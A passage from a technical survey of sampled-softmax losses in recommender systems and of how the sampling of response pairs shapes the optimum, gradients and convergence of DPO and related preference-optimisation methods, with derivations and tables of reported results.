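| SASRec, MovieLens | 0.0179 | 0.1248 | 0.1400 | 0.1524 | 0.1647 |
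| SASRec, Gowalla | 0.0301 | 0.0308 | 0.0368 | 0.0398 | 0.0470 |
| SASRec, Electronics | 0.0148 | 0.0170 | 0.0231 | 0.0260 | 0.0355 |

Every row improves as negatives are added, as the formulas predict, but the number needed depends heavily on the setting. With 100 negatives, matrix factorization on MovieLens comes within 1% of the full softmax, while SASRec on Electronics still has a gap of more than 25%. For SASRec on MovieLens, the sevenfold jump between 5 and 10 negatives is much too large to explain by the error halving when the negatives double. It is more likely that the training run with 5 negatives failed.

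Pu and colleagues also report that extra negatives barely help NCE, and attribute this to its fixed bias. Their matrix factorization results do show little gain, with NDCG on MovieLens staying between 0.240 and 0.243. With SASRec, however, NDCG on the same dataset rises from 0.017 to 0.133 as negatives are added. NCE's minimiser doesn't depend on $m$, so a fixed error in the loss value is a doubtful explanation for either result.

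Harder negatives helped in every case. Pu and colleagues drew 500 candidates and kept the 100 with the highest scores, instead of drawing 100 items uniformly. For sampled softmax with matrix factorization, NDCG rose from 0.0848 to 0.0908 on Gowalla and from 0.2644 to 0.2739 on MovieLens. They attribute the gains to lower bias, because the proposal distribution moves closer to the softmax. Lower bias can't be the whole explanation, because the MovieLens result exceeds the full softmax's 0.2661. Concentrating on the strongest competitors probably also improves a metric that counts only the top of the list.

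### More negatives or a larger batch

Memory limits how many negatives a system can use. In *Batch Size or Negatives?*, Sabitov, Volkov and Zaytsev (2026) quote measurements of SASRec with a million items and a full softmax, where the scores and related quantities in the last layer take up 286 GB and everything else takes about 1.2 GB. They ask how to choose the batch size $b$ and the number of sampled items $m$ when the total number of scores, $B = b \times m$, is fixed. A larger batch reduces the noise from the choice of training examples, and more sampled items reduce the noise from the choice of negatives.

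Under simplifying assumptions, including normally distributed scores, they bound the gradient's variance by a constant plus a multiple of

$$\frac{c_1}{b} + \frac{c_2}{B\,m}.$$

The second term has an extra $B$ in its denominator, so it is small when the budget is large, however the budget is divided. The minimum is at $b = B\sqrt{c_1/c_2}$ and $m = \sqrt{c_2/c_1}$, so any extra memory would go to a larger batch, and the number of sampled items would stay constant. Their setup does not allow this, because the whole batch shares one set of sampled items, which must contain every example's positive. If the positives are distinct, $m$ cannot be smaller than $b$. The practical rule is therefore $b = m = \sqrt{B}$.

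The proof divides the noise from sampling items by the batch size, as if each example had its own sample. But examples that share a sample also share its errors, so the theorem overstates how much of this noise is removed by averaging over the batch, and the best $m$ is probably larger.

Sabitov and colleagues tested three ways of dividing a budget of 16,384 scores, using SASRec and five random seeds, and measured NDCG@10.

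| Dataset and optimizer | Batch 32, 512 items | Batch 64, 256 items | Batch 128, 128 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-1M, Adam | 0.0361 | 0.0373 | 0.0359 |
| Gowalla, Adam | 0.0649 | 0.0858 | 0.0889 |
| Netflix, Adam | 0.0378 | 0.0377 | 0.0388 |
| MovieLens-20M, Adam | 0.0189 | 0.0197 | 0.0201 |
| MovieLens-1M, SGD | 0.0339 | 0.0372 | 0.0363 |
| Gowalla, SGD | 0.0349 | 0.0498 | 0.0369 |
| Netflix, SGD | 0.0389 | 0.0347 | 0.0375 |
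| MovieLens-20M, SGD | 0.0176 | 0.0138 | 0.0093 |

With Adam, the optimizer that usually did better, the equal split scored highest on three of four datasets, but only the gain on Gowalla was large. With plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), it never scored highest, and on MovieLens-20M its score was about half that of the smallest batch.

Sabitov and colleagues rely more on a second measure, the area under the validation loss curve, which favours the equal split everywhere except on MovieLens-1M with SGD. The area is the loss summed over training steps. Every run made the same number of passes through the data, so doubling the batch size halves the number of steps and roughly halves the area, even if learning is no faster. On MovieLens-20M with SGD, the area falls from 233 to 121 to 62, almost exactly as the step count alone would predict. The NDCG figures are better evidence, and they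 support the rule only with Adam.

The three splits differ in their proposal distribution as well as in the number of negatives. With 128 examples and 128 items, the positives fill the whole set, so all the negatives are in-batch. With 32 examples and 512 items, most negatives are sampled uniformly.

Sabitov and colleagues also tried a bias correction that rescales the sampled probabilities to match the full softmax on average, and found no significant difference in speed or final quality. For the uniform negatives, the correction should have little effect on where training ends. By the classification argument, an uncorrected sampled softmax already has the right minimiser when every item is equally likely to be drawn.

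## DPO on labelled comparisons: when the sampling distribution drops out

Unlike the recommenders' losses, DPO needs no correction for how often the sampler draws each response, as long as it trains on labelled comparisons. However, real preference datasets often break at least one of the conditions this guarantee depends on.

### The ordered-pair rule

Let $f(a,b)$ be the share of training examples in which $a$ is the preferred response and $b$ the dispreferred one. Write $\Delta = \hat r_\theta(a) - \hat r_\theta(b)$ for the gap between their implicit rewards. The opening section found the best gap for C and A by setting the derivative of their loss to zero. The same step works for any pair and gives the *ordered-pair rule*:

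$$\Delta = \log\frac{f(a,b)}{f(b,a)}.$$

The rule holds for any logistic loss on a score difference, wherever the pairs come from. But $n$ responses form $n(n-1)/2$ pairs with only $n-1$ independent score differences. A model can therefore satisfy the rule for every pair at once only if, for any responses $a$, $b$ and $c$, the log ratio for $(a,c)$ equals the sum of the log ratios for $(a,b)$ and $(b,c)$.

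For labelled comparisons, $f(a,b) = m(a,b)\,P(a \succ b)$, where $m(a,b)$ is the probability that the sampler draws the pair and $P(a \succ b)$ is the probability that the rater then prefers $a$. Since $m(a,b)$ cancels, $f(a,b)/f(b,a) = P(a \succ b)/P(b \succ a)$. This holds even if the two responses come from different models or the sampler changes during training. Under Bradley-Terry, the ratio is $e^{r(a)-r(b)}$, so the log ratios for $(a,b)$ and $(b,c)$ sum to the one for $(a,c)$, and the implicit reward gap equals the true gap for every pair. The minimiser is then $\pi^*$.

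The four-response example from the opening section confirms this. The table gives the share of training examples with each ordering, for pairs drawn from the reference policy and for pairs drawn uniformly.

| Orderings | Reference policy | Uniform | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| B over A, A over B | 0.200, 0.100 | 0.083, 0.042 | 2 |
| C over A, A over C | 0.080, 0.020 | 0.100, 0.025 | 4 |
| C over D, D over C | 0.016, 0.004 | 0.100, 0.025 | 4 |

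The pair C and D is six times as common under uniform sampling, yet the ratio stays at 4. When nobody compared the responses, uniform negatives gave C and A a ratio of 0.8. The sampler doesn't have to draw every pair. Under Bradley-Terry, comparing A with B, B with C and C with D is enough, because the other reward gaps are sums of those three.

Kim, Bae and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution*, write the same rule in terms of the policy:

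$$\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b)}\left(\frac{f(a,b)}{f(b,a)}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

For C and A this is $0.2 \times 4 = 0.8$, which matches $0.25/0.3125$. Since these ratios identify the policy completely, any loss that fits them will do, and DPO's logistic loss is only one option. Let $R = e^{-\Delta}$ be the model's odds that the dispreferred response would have won. Kim and colleagues prove that, for any strictly convex and smooth function $h$, the loss

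$$\mathbb{E}\big[h'(R)\,R - h(R) - h'(1/R)\big]$$

has the same minimiser, provided the model is flexible enough. The last term is the clever part. A direct fit would need the true ratio for each pair, which nobody observes, but swapping the roles of the two responses turns that unknown into an average over the data.

With $h(R) = (R-1)^2$, for example, the loss is $R^2 - 2/R$ plus a constant. For C and A it averages $0.8(R^2 - 2/R) + 0.2(1/R^2 - 2R)$, which is smallest at $R = 1/4$, as with DPO. The choice of $h$ changes only how strongly each pair affects the model during training. Llama-3-8B-Instruct trained with one member of the family reached a 55.9% win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark that uses a language model as the judge and corrects the score for answer length. Because the minimiser is the same, any advantage over DPO must come from imperfect training, limited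 data or a model that can't fit every ratio.

### Preferences that no reward explains

Without Bradley-Terry, the log ratios need not add up, and DPO has to compromise between pairs. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, work out the compromise for pairs drawn independently from a distribution $\mu$ that covers every response. DPO then has a unique optimum, at which every response $k$ satisfies

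$$\sum_i \mu_i\,P(k \succ i) = \sum_i \mu_i\,Q(k \succ i),$$

where $Q$ is the Bradley-Terry model implied by the trained policy. In other words, the policy reproduces each response's average win rate against the opponents that the sampler supplies. If $P$ doesn't fit Bradley-Terry, a different mix of opponents can mean a different policy.

A preference cycle shows this dependence on the sampling distribution. Suppose raters prefer response 1 to 2, 2 to 3, and 3 to 1, each time in four judgments out of five, with a uniform reference policy and $\beta = 1$. Uniform sampling gives each response a probability of 1/3. If the sampler instead draws response 1 half the time and the others a quarter of the time each, solving the condition gives responses 1, 2 and 3 probabilities of 0.32, 0.24 and 0.44. Response 3 gets the highest probability because it usually beats response 1, which is sampled most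 often. If response 2 is the one sampled half the time, response 1 gets the 0.44.

Chen and colleagues prove that the DPO optimum is the same for all such samplers if and only if the preferences fit Bradley-Terry exactly. The "only if" half holds because a sampler can concentrate almost entirely on one pair, which forces the fitted odds for that pair to match the raters' odds. A single policy that is optimal under every sampler must therefore match the raters' odds on every pair, so the preferences must fit Bradley-Terry. When they don't, more data doesn't remove the sampler's influence.

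The theorem doesn't say how large the influence is, and for preferences that nearly fit Bradley-Terry it should be small. Chen and colleagues do establish a direction for small changes. Shifting the sampler slightly towards uniform, or towards the response with the lowest implicit reward, shrinks a weighted average of the reward gaps. Sampling that favours the top responses tends to do the opposite and produce a more concentrated policy. (IPO, a later alternative to DPO, has an optimum that depends on the sampler even under Bradley-Terry.)

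### A policy that cannot express the reward

The cancellation also assumes that the model can set each gap freely. A language model has far fewer parameters than there are possible responses, so changing one probability changes others. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, show that DPO then picks the policy that minimises

$$\sum_{a,b} n_{a,b}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(P(a \succ b)\,\|\,Q(a \succ b)\big),$$

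where $n_{a,b}$ is the number of comparisons of $a$ and $b$. If some policy in the class fits every pair, each term is zero and the counts don't matter. Otherwise they decide which pairs the policy fits well and which it sacrifices.

Their example has three responses with rewards 2, 3 and 1, a uniform reference policy, and a model with a single parameter $\theta$ that gives the responses probabilities proportional to $e^\theta$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1. Raising response 1 forces response 2 down. The raters follow Bradley-Terry exactly and the data are unlimited. Working the example through with $\beta = 1$ gives:

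| Policy | Response 1 (reward 2) | Response 2 (reward 3) | Response 3 (reward 1) | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 2.00 |
| DPO, equal counts for the three pairs | 0.21 | 0.48 | 0.31 | 2.17 |
| DPO, nearly all comparisons between 1 and 3 | 0.67 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 1.85 |
| Best policy this model can express | 0.09 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 2.42 |

When most comparisons are between responses 1 and 3, DPO fits that pair perfectly by setting $\theta = 1$. This makes the best response the least likely and leaves the policy worse than before training. All three responses appear in the data and in the reference policy, so better coverage wouldn't help.

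Training a separate reward model first avoids this failure, because the reward model can represent the rewards even when the policy can't. To get a similar result in one stage, Gopalan and colleagues propose AuxDPO, which adds extra variables to the implicit rewards. These variables absorb the part of the reward that the policy can't express, and can vary only in directions that don't change the best achievable policy near the reference. In their language-model experiments, AuxDPO matched held-out human preferences better than DPO did. Their theory is most accurate for large $\beta$, when the policy stays close to the reference, and a one-parameter model is an extreme case. How much the problem affects modern language models is an open question.

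### Responses that nobody sampled

If the sampler never draws a response, the data contain no ratio for it and the loss doesn't determine its probability. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2025) states that a DPO step leaves the probability of such a response unchanged. Strictly, in a model with one free score per response, the step leaves the response's score unchanged, but its probability still shifts when the other scores change the normalising sum. In a neural network, responses share parameters, so the probability can move a lot.

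Asadi, Han and colleagues (2025), in *C2-DPO*, show how little the loss constrains these responses. They change the standard alignment objective so that the KL penalty covers only the responses in the dataset, then repeat DPO's derivation. The optimal policy is different, but the loss is the same as in DPO. We therefore can't tell from a DPO loss alone whether the original objective restrains the policy everywhere or only on the sampled responses.

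The changed objective also has an odd optimum. Any probability outside the dataset goes to the unsampled response with the highest reward, $r_{\max}$, because no penalty applies there. For a sampled response, setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\pi(y) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{-1}\,e^{(r(y)-r_{\max})/\beta}.$$

If some unsampled response is at least as good as $y$, the probability of $y$ falls to at most 37% of its reference value, whether $y$ was preferred or dispreferred.

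In the running example, suppose the raters only ever compare A with B. All three of these policies minimise the DPO loss:

| Policy | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended optimum | 0.313 | 0.375 | 0.250 | 0.063 |
| Gradient descent from the reference, one free score per response | 0.362 | 0.434 | 0.102 | 0.102 |
| KL penalty on A and B only | 0.046 | 0.055 | 0.899 | 0 |

In each, B is 1.2 times as probable as A, and the data can establish only that ratio. C happens to be the best response here, but the loss would be just as low if D had the 0.899 instead.

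Actual training is less extreme than the last row. When Asadi and colleagues trained Zephyr-7B with DPO, a larger $\beta$ kept the whole policy closer to the reference, even though the loss contains no explicit penalty for unsampled responses. They also saw the combined log-probability of preferred and dispreferred responses drop sharply, as in the Olmo run that Lambert describes. As a remedy, they constrain how much the pair's probability can change.

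Guo, Li and Chen (2025), in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, trace the same problem to a regulariser hidden in DPO's loss. They split the average loss into a term that uses the preference labels and a term that keeps the policy near the reference. The second term needs no labels, so it could cover every response, but standard DPO estimates it from the labelled pairs alone. Guo and colleagues instead treat all unsampled responses as a single extra response, whose probability is one minus the sum of the sampled responses' probabilities. This takes almost no extra compute and determines the total probability of the responses outside the dataset, but not how that total is divided among them.

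### Pairs selected by their scores

Many datasets contain only some of the pairs that someone judged or scored. Selection is harmless if the chance of keeping a pair doesn't depend on which one won. Otherwise, selection multiplies the ratio $f(a,b)/f(b,a)$ by the chance of keeping the pair when $a$ wins divided by the chance of keeping it when $b$ wins, so the result depends on the sampling process again.

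Best-against-worst selection is the usual case. Suppose a rater ranks three responses by first picking the best with probability proportional to its Bradley-Terry strength $s$, then choosing between the other two in the same way. The dataset keeps the top and bottom responses. If the third response is $c$, then $a$ ends up first and $b$ last with probability

$$\frac{s_a}{s_a+s_b+s_c}\cdot\frac{s_c}{s_b+s_c}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{f(a,b)}{f(b,a)} = \frac{s_a}{s_b}\cdot\frac{s_a+s_c}{s_b+s_c}.$$

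The extra factor exaggerates the gap. For C and A the ratio should be 4, but it is 8 when the third response is B and 10 when it is D. A fresh judgment of the selected pair would bring it back to 4. If a noiseless reward model supplies the scores, the ratio is infinite (see the opening section), and the final gap depends on when training stops.

The selection rule is then part of the objective. *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits* (2026) shows that if two rules produce the same number of pairs, their DPO losses differ by at most a constant times the fraction of pairs they don't share. A similar bound holds for the gradients. Two rules that select the same best responses can therefore still train different policies if they pair those responses with different negatives.

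*Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) measures how much the choice of pairs matters by scoring many responses per prompt with a reward model and training Llama-3-8B-Instruct on pairs from different parts of the score distribution. Pairing a response two standard deviations above the mean with a response two standard deviations below it gave a length-controlled win rate of 48.2%, about three points more than the conventional pairing of highest with lowest. When the lower-scoring response was instead one standard deviation above the mean, the win rate was only 34.6%. These results don't contradict sampling invariance, which assumes Bradley-Terry judgments, because here the higher-scoring response always wins.

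### What preferred and dispreferred responses contribute

The ordered-pair rule treats the two sides of a pair symmetrically, but the results of experiments with selected pairs are far from symmetric. Pan and colleagues started from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model after supervised fine-tuning (training on example responses). They collected five responses per prompt, for 4,603 prompts from Open Assistant 2 and 41,633 from UltraFeedback, and a 27-billion-parameter reward model ranked each set of five from best to worst. One set of runs kept the best response as the preferred one and varied the rejected one. Another kept the worst response as the rejected one and varied the preferred one. The results are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, averaged over three seeds. The starting model scored 12.7%.

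| Preferred / dispreferred | Open Assistant 2 | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|
| Best / worst | 20.9% | 36.5% |
| Best / low | 19.2% | 34.5% |
| Best / medium | 19.3% | 34.2% |
| Best / high | 19.6% | 33.6% |
| High / worst | 17.4% | 30.9% |
| Medium / worst | 17.0% | 26.7% |
| Low / worst | 15.2% | 25.8% |

On UltraFeedback, changing the quality of the preferred response shifts the win rate by almost 11 points, while changing the quality of the dispreferred response shifts it by 3. In these runs, a better preferred response also widens the quality gap between the two responses, so Pan and colleagues tested the two effects separately. Better preferred responses raised the win rate from 24.3% to 33.0% when the gap was held nearly constant. Nearly doubling the gap with the preferred responses fixed raised it only from 31.6% to 33.0%.

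They explain the asymmetry with a formula for DPO's minimiser,

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y)}{\pi_l(y)}\right)^{1/\beta},$$

where $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$ are the overall distributions of preferred and dispreferred responses. This is the ordered-pair rule for $f(a,b) = \pi_w(a)\,\pi_l(b)$, so it assumes that the two responses in a pair are independent. Labelled comparisons violate the assumption, since one response won because of what the other was. Applied to the four-response example, with pairs of two different responses, the formula implies a ratio for C and A of 6.0 under reference sampling and 5.9 under uniform sampling, where the true minimiser gives 4 under both. It describes assumed negatives better than labelled ones.

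The experiments don't depend on the formula, and one comparison directly supports their conclusion. Supervised fine-tuning on the best UltraFeedback responses, with no negatives, reached 35.8%, almost as high as DPO's 36.5%. The negatives did help on other tests. DPO scored 62.2% on TruthfulQA, which tests resistance to common misconceptions, against 57.1% for fine-tuning, and 77.4% against 74.1% on a test of following instructions.

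The source of the negatives may also matter more than their quality. When Pan and colleagues replaced 10% of the data with pairs whose dispreferred response came from the model being trained, the win rate rose from 34.5% to 39.4%. When the preferred responses were low quality, the same change raised the win rate by only about two points.

*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) qualifies the claim that preferred responses set a ceiling. It builds 21 datasets from models of different sizes, labelling the larger model's response as preferred. Performance rose with the average quality gap up to a threshold, then levelled off. Pairs whose preferred responses came from a weak 3-billion-parameter model worked as well as the much stronger Tülu 3 preference data, whereas supervised fine-tuning helped only when the responses came from a model better than the one being trained. A model can therefore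 learn something from the gap that neither response demonstrates. Both studies found that widening an already large gap brings little benefit. A follow-up, *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026), examines training on pairs that all come from just two models. Under the ordered-pair rule, anything that reliably distinguishes the larger model's text from the smaller one's then counts as preferred, including habits unrelated to quality.

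### Why the sampler still affects speed and variance

When every condition holds, the minimiser is the same for every sampler, but some samplers need far more data than others to estimate it accurately. For a single pair, the estimated reward gap has a variance of roughly $1/(N p(1-p))$, where $N$ is the number of times raters compare the pair and $p$ is the chance that the first response wins. With 10,000 comparisons drawn from the reference policy, raters compare A and C about 1,000 times, and the standard error of their gap is 0.08. If the sampler drew C with probability 0.001 instead of 0.1, raters would compare them about 10 times and the standard error would be 0.8, more than half the true gap of 1.39.

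*PILAF* (Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2025) extends this calculation to a model with shared parameters. A pair is informative if $p(1-p)$ is large, which favours responses of similar quality, and if the two responses would push the parameters in very different directions. This seems to conflict with *Finding the Sweet Spot*, where narrow gaps did badly, and with *Reveal the Mystery of DPO* (2025), which proves a faster convergence bound for pairs with large margins. The labels probably explain part of the conflict. Under Bradley-Terry, repeated judgments of a close pair favour each response some of the time, and the proportion measures the gap. A reward model that always gives the same verdict provides no such proportion, so its errors matter most on close pairs. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) found that selecting difficult pairs by DPO's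 implicit reward worked better than a margin-based method, so the choice of gap matters too.

The sampler also affects DPO's gradient. Let $\Delta^*$ be the true reward gap for a pair and $\hat\Delta$ the implicit one. DPO pushes on the pair in proportion to $\sigma(\Delta^*) - \sigma(\hat\Delta)$, while the gradient of the full KL-regularised objective contains $\Delta^* - \hat\Delta$. The two are related by

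$$\sigma(\Delta^*) - \sigma(\hat\Delta) \approx \sigma'(\hat\Delta)\,(\Delta^* - \hat\Delta).$$

The slope $\sigma'$ is 0.25 at a gap of zero and 0.045 at a gap of three, so DPO responds less than a fifth as strongly to the same error on a widely separated pair. Drawing each pair more often by a factor of $1/\sigma'(\hat\Delta)$ compensates. This factor happens to be easy to sample, because

$$\frac{1}{\sigma'(\hat\Delta)} = 2 + e^{\hat\Delta} + e^{-\hat\Delta}.$$

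The 2 corresponds to drawing both responses from the current policy. The exponentials correspond to drawing one response from the policy reweighted by $e^{\hat r}$, which favours responses with high implicit reward, and the other from the policy reweighted by $e^{-\hat r}$. Feng and colleagues prove that, with the right mixture of these two kinds of pair, DPO's gradient points in the same direction as the full objective's, up to a second-order error. The sampler thus removes most of the gradient bias without changing the minimiser.

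*The Crucial Role of Samplers in Online Direct Preference Optimization* (Shi, Zhou and Du, 2024) derives nearly the same mixture by analysing how fast DPO converges. The analysis assumes a separately adjustable score for each response, rewards between 0 and 1, and exact gradients. With uniform sampling, the largest error in any reward gap after $T$ steps is at most $0.588^T$. With the paper's mixture, it is at most $0.611^{2^T-1}$. After five steps, these bounds are 0.07 and 0.0000002. The paper also constructs a three-response case in which uniform sampling can't match the faster rate. With noisy gradients, the mixture is only guaranteed to reduce the error quickly to a multiple of the noise, so real training gains much less than the exact rates suggest.

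Both groups approximate the reweighted policies by combining the token scores of the current and reference models. Shi and colleagues compared three sources of pairs on Safe-RLHF. After three rounds, the trained model beat the reference policy on 73.3% of test prompts with pairs from the reference policy, 78.3% with pairs from the current policy and 80.7% with pairs from the mixture. Most of the improvement came from sampling the current policy instead of the reference policy. Feng and colleagues later trained Llama-3.1-8B on helpfulness and harmlessness prompts, sampling new pairs either once per round or at every step. The objective in the table is the reward minus 0.1 times the KL divergence, so higher is better.

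| Sampler | Per round: KL | Per round: objective | Every step: KL | Every step: objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current policy | 35.2 | −13.68 | 21.5 | −7.11 |
| Best and worst of 8 by implicit reward, then labelled | 32.4 | −13.37 | 12.4 | −6.77 |
| One from the current policy, one from the reference (with a modified loss) | 22.9 | −12.80 | 16.5 | −8.96 |
| PILAF mixture | 25.0 | −12.30 | 15.4 | −6.42 |

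In the per-round runs, the mixture matched the other samplers' final rewards with about 40% less training. It needs an average of three model passes per pair, compared with two for plain sampling, but it doesn't need more labels, which matters when people provide them.

*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) explains why sampling from the current policy helps so much. Both offline and on-policy DPO first need enough pairs for the starting policy to cover the good responses. To reduce the error to $\varepsilon$, offline DPO then needs $1/\varepsilon^2$ times as much data, because it keeps sampling from the same policy. On-policy DPO needs a number of rounds proportional to $\ln(1/\varepsilon)$, because each improved policy produces good responses more often, which gives the next round better data. For an error of 0.01, ignoring constants, offline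 DPO needs 10,000 times as much data and on-policy DPO needs about 5 rounds.

In the experiments by Shi, Feng and their colleagues, a reward model labelled the pairs according to Bradley-Terry, so the preferences themselves did not make the optimum depend on the sampler. Human preferences are not guaranteed to follow Bradley-Terry, so with human raters a faster sampler may also lead to a different policy.

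## DPO with negatives nobody compared: SPIN, S-DPO and SPRec

Several methods apply the DPO loss to pairs of responses that nobody has compared. They take the positive from existing data, such as a demonstration answer or an item a user bought, and draw the negative from a sampler. This saves the cost of labelling but makes the policy depend on the sampler, a dependence that labelled comparisons prevent.

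### The minimiser

Let positives come from a distribution $p(y \mid x)$ and negatives, independently, from $q(y \mid x)$. Then $f(a,b) = p(a)\,q(b)$, and the ordered-pair rule gives

$$\hat r_\theta(a) - \hat r_\theta(b) = \log\frac{p(a)\,q(b)}{p(b)\,q(a)} = \log\frac{p(a)}{q(a)} - \log\frac{p(b)}{q(b)}.$$

The right-hand side is a difference between one number for $a$ and one for $b$. A flexible model can therefore satisfy the rule for every pair at once, with no need for the Bradley-Terry model. Since $\hat r_\theta = \beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, the minimiser is

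$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\left(\frac{p(y \mid x)}{q(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *SPRec*, a paper on language models as recommenders, state this as their first theorem. They first fit a reward to the pairs, which gives $r = \log p - \log q$ plus a constant, and then insert it into the formula for the intended optimum. It is the same formula that Pan and colleagues proposed for DPO in general, and here its assumption of independent responses holds. (If the sampler skips the positive, $q(y)$ becomes $q(y)(1-q(y))$. That changes nothing for uniform negatives and very little in a large catalogue.)

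The formula assumes unlimited data. In a real dataset, a long demonstration appears once as a positive, and the sampler almost certainly won't reproduce it word for word. Minimising the loss exactly on that dataset would widen the margin between demonstrations and samples without limit, so the outcome also depends on when training stops and on which internal features the network shares across responses.

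### The reference term as a logQ correction

With $\beta = 1$, the DPO loss for one pair is

$$-\log \frac{e^{\log \pi_\theta(y_w) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)}}{e^{\log \pi_\theta(y_w) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)} + e^{\log \pi_\theta(y_l) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}}.$$

This is YouTube's corrected softmax with a single negative, where the score is $\log \pi_\theta$ and the proposal is $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. DPO subtracts $\log \pi_{\text{ref}}$ because of its KL penalty, while the recommender loss subtracts $\log q$ to correct for how it samples negatives. When the reference policy generates the negatives, the two subtractions are the same. By the classification argument, the policy then learns $p$ exactly, even with one negative per positive.

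If the negatives come from anywhere else, DPO still subtracts $\log \pi_{\text{ref}}$, so it applies a logQ correction with the wrong sampling probabilities. The policy becomes proportional to $p\,\pi_{\text{ref}}/q$. For the four-response example, with positives from the intended optimum, the minimisers are:

| Loss and source of negatives | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution of the positives | 0.313 | 0.375 | 0.250 | 0.063 |
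| DPO, β = 1, reference policy | 0.313 | 0.375 | 0.250 | 0.063 |
| DPO, β = 1, uniform | 0.521 | 0.375 | 0.083 | 0.021 |
| DPO, β = 0.5, reference policy | 0.147 | 0.353 | 0.471 | 0.029 |
| DPO, β = 0.1, reference policy | 0.000 | 0.003 | 0.997 | 0.000 |
| DPO, β = 0.1, uniform | 0.211 | 0.784 | 0.005 | 0.000 |
| No reference, β = 1, reference policy | 0.125 | 0.250 | 0.500 | 0.125 |
| No reference, β = 1, uniform | 0.313 | 0.375 | 0.250 | 0.063 |

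With uniform negatives and $\beta = 1$, the reference probabilities count twice (as in the word2vec section), so C ends up below the 0.1 it had before training.

Setting $\beta$ to a value other than 1 also moves the minimiser away from $p$. With reference negatives it is $\pi_{\text{ref}}(p/\pi_{\text{ref}})^{1/\beta}$, so $\beta = 0.1$ raises the ratio to the tenth power. If the positives already come from an optimum with penalty strength $\beta_0$, the result is the optimum for $\beta_0\beta$, so a $\beta$ below 1 weakens the penalty further. Pan and colleagues put the usual range for DPO at 0.03 to 0.1. Those values suit labelled comparisons, where $\beta$ converts a reward gap into a probability ratio, but with assumed negatives they make the optimal policy far more concentrated than the data.

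### Losses that drop the reference

*SimPO* (2024) removes the reference model from the loss. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) sets out its reward as the average log probability per token, multiplied by $\beta$, with a target margin $\gamma$ subtracted from the difference:

$$L_{\text{SimPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\ell_\theta(y_w) - \ell_\theta(y_l)] - \gamma\big)\big], \qquad \ell_\theta(y) = \frac{\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{|y|}.$$

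$|y|$ is the number of tokens in a response. The aim is for the training reward to rank responses in the same order as the model's likelihood, which DPO's reward often fails to do. Saving memory is a weaker reason, since *SimPO* notes in a footnote that DPO could use as little memory by running the reference model separately.

Removing only the reference gives $\pi \propto (p/q)^{1/\beta}$. When $\beta = 1$, uniform negatives give $\pi = p$, which is correct because uniform sampling needs no correction, while negatives from the reference policy give $\pi \propto p/\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the ratio that word2vec learns. With labelled comparisons, the policy still does not depend on the sampler, but it becomes proportional to $e^{r/\beta}$, so two responses with equal rewards get equal probabilities even if the reference model would rarely write one of them.

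Won, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Information*, confirmed both parts of this on small softmax models whose distributions they knew exactly. They drew positives from the reference and chose negatives for which DPO should reach a given target. DPO with $\beta = 1$ converged to the target. The same loss without the reference term converged to the target divided by the reference, then normalised. SimPO and three other losses recovered the target less well than DPO.

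Length normalisation changes the exponent from $1/\beta$ to $|y|/\beta$. On 100-token responses, SimPO with $\beta = 10$ multiplies the log probability by 0.1, as DPO does with $\beta = 0.1$. Longer responses get a larger exponent, so at the minimiser the same data ratio affects the probability of a long answer more than that of a short one.

A margin brings back dependence on the sampler, even for labelled comparisons that fit Bradley-Terry perfectly. For a pair that appears in the two orders with frequencies $a$ and $b$, setting the derivative to zero gives $a\,\sigma(\gamma - \Delta) = b\,\sigma(\gamma + \Delta)$. With $\gamma = 1$, data odds of 4 become fitted odds of 8.6, and data odds of 2 become 3.3. In the example, C should beat B by 2 to 1 and B should beat A by 2 to 1. Fitting those two pairs would put C ahead of A by $3.3 \times 3.3 = 11$, but fitting C and A directly gives 8.6.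 No policy can match all three fitted odds, so the result depends on how often each pair appears.

A reference-free loss is better suited to recommenders that sample negatives uniformly. *On Negative-aware Preference Optimization for Recommendation* (Ding, Liu et al., 2025) builds on SimPO and reports about 13% better accuracy and less popularity bias than earlier methods. The negatives it shares between users in a batch are drawn at random, so popular items aren't over-represented as they are in YouTube's in-batch negatives, which are items other users chose. To save computation, the method also reuses the log probability that the model gave each shared item under the other user's prompt. It does this only between users with similar histories, but the value in the denominator is still an estimate for the other user.

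### Choosing negatives to reach a given target

The formula also works backwards. Suppose the positives come from the reference policy, which is roughly true when engineers first fine-tune the reference on the preferred responses. Won and colleagues ask which negatives would make DPO arrive at a chosen target $\pi^*$, and prove that only one distribution does:

$$q(y) \propto \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{1+\beta}}{\pi^*(y)^{\beta}}.$$

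The negatives should over-represent whatever the target policy should produce less often. In the example with $\beta = 1$, the right sampler draws A, B, C and D with probabilities 0.645, 0.194, 0.032 and 0.129. C makes up 10% of the positives but only 3% of the negatives, and this difference alone raises its probability to 0.25.

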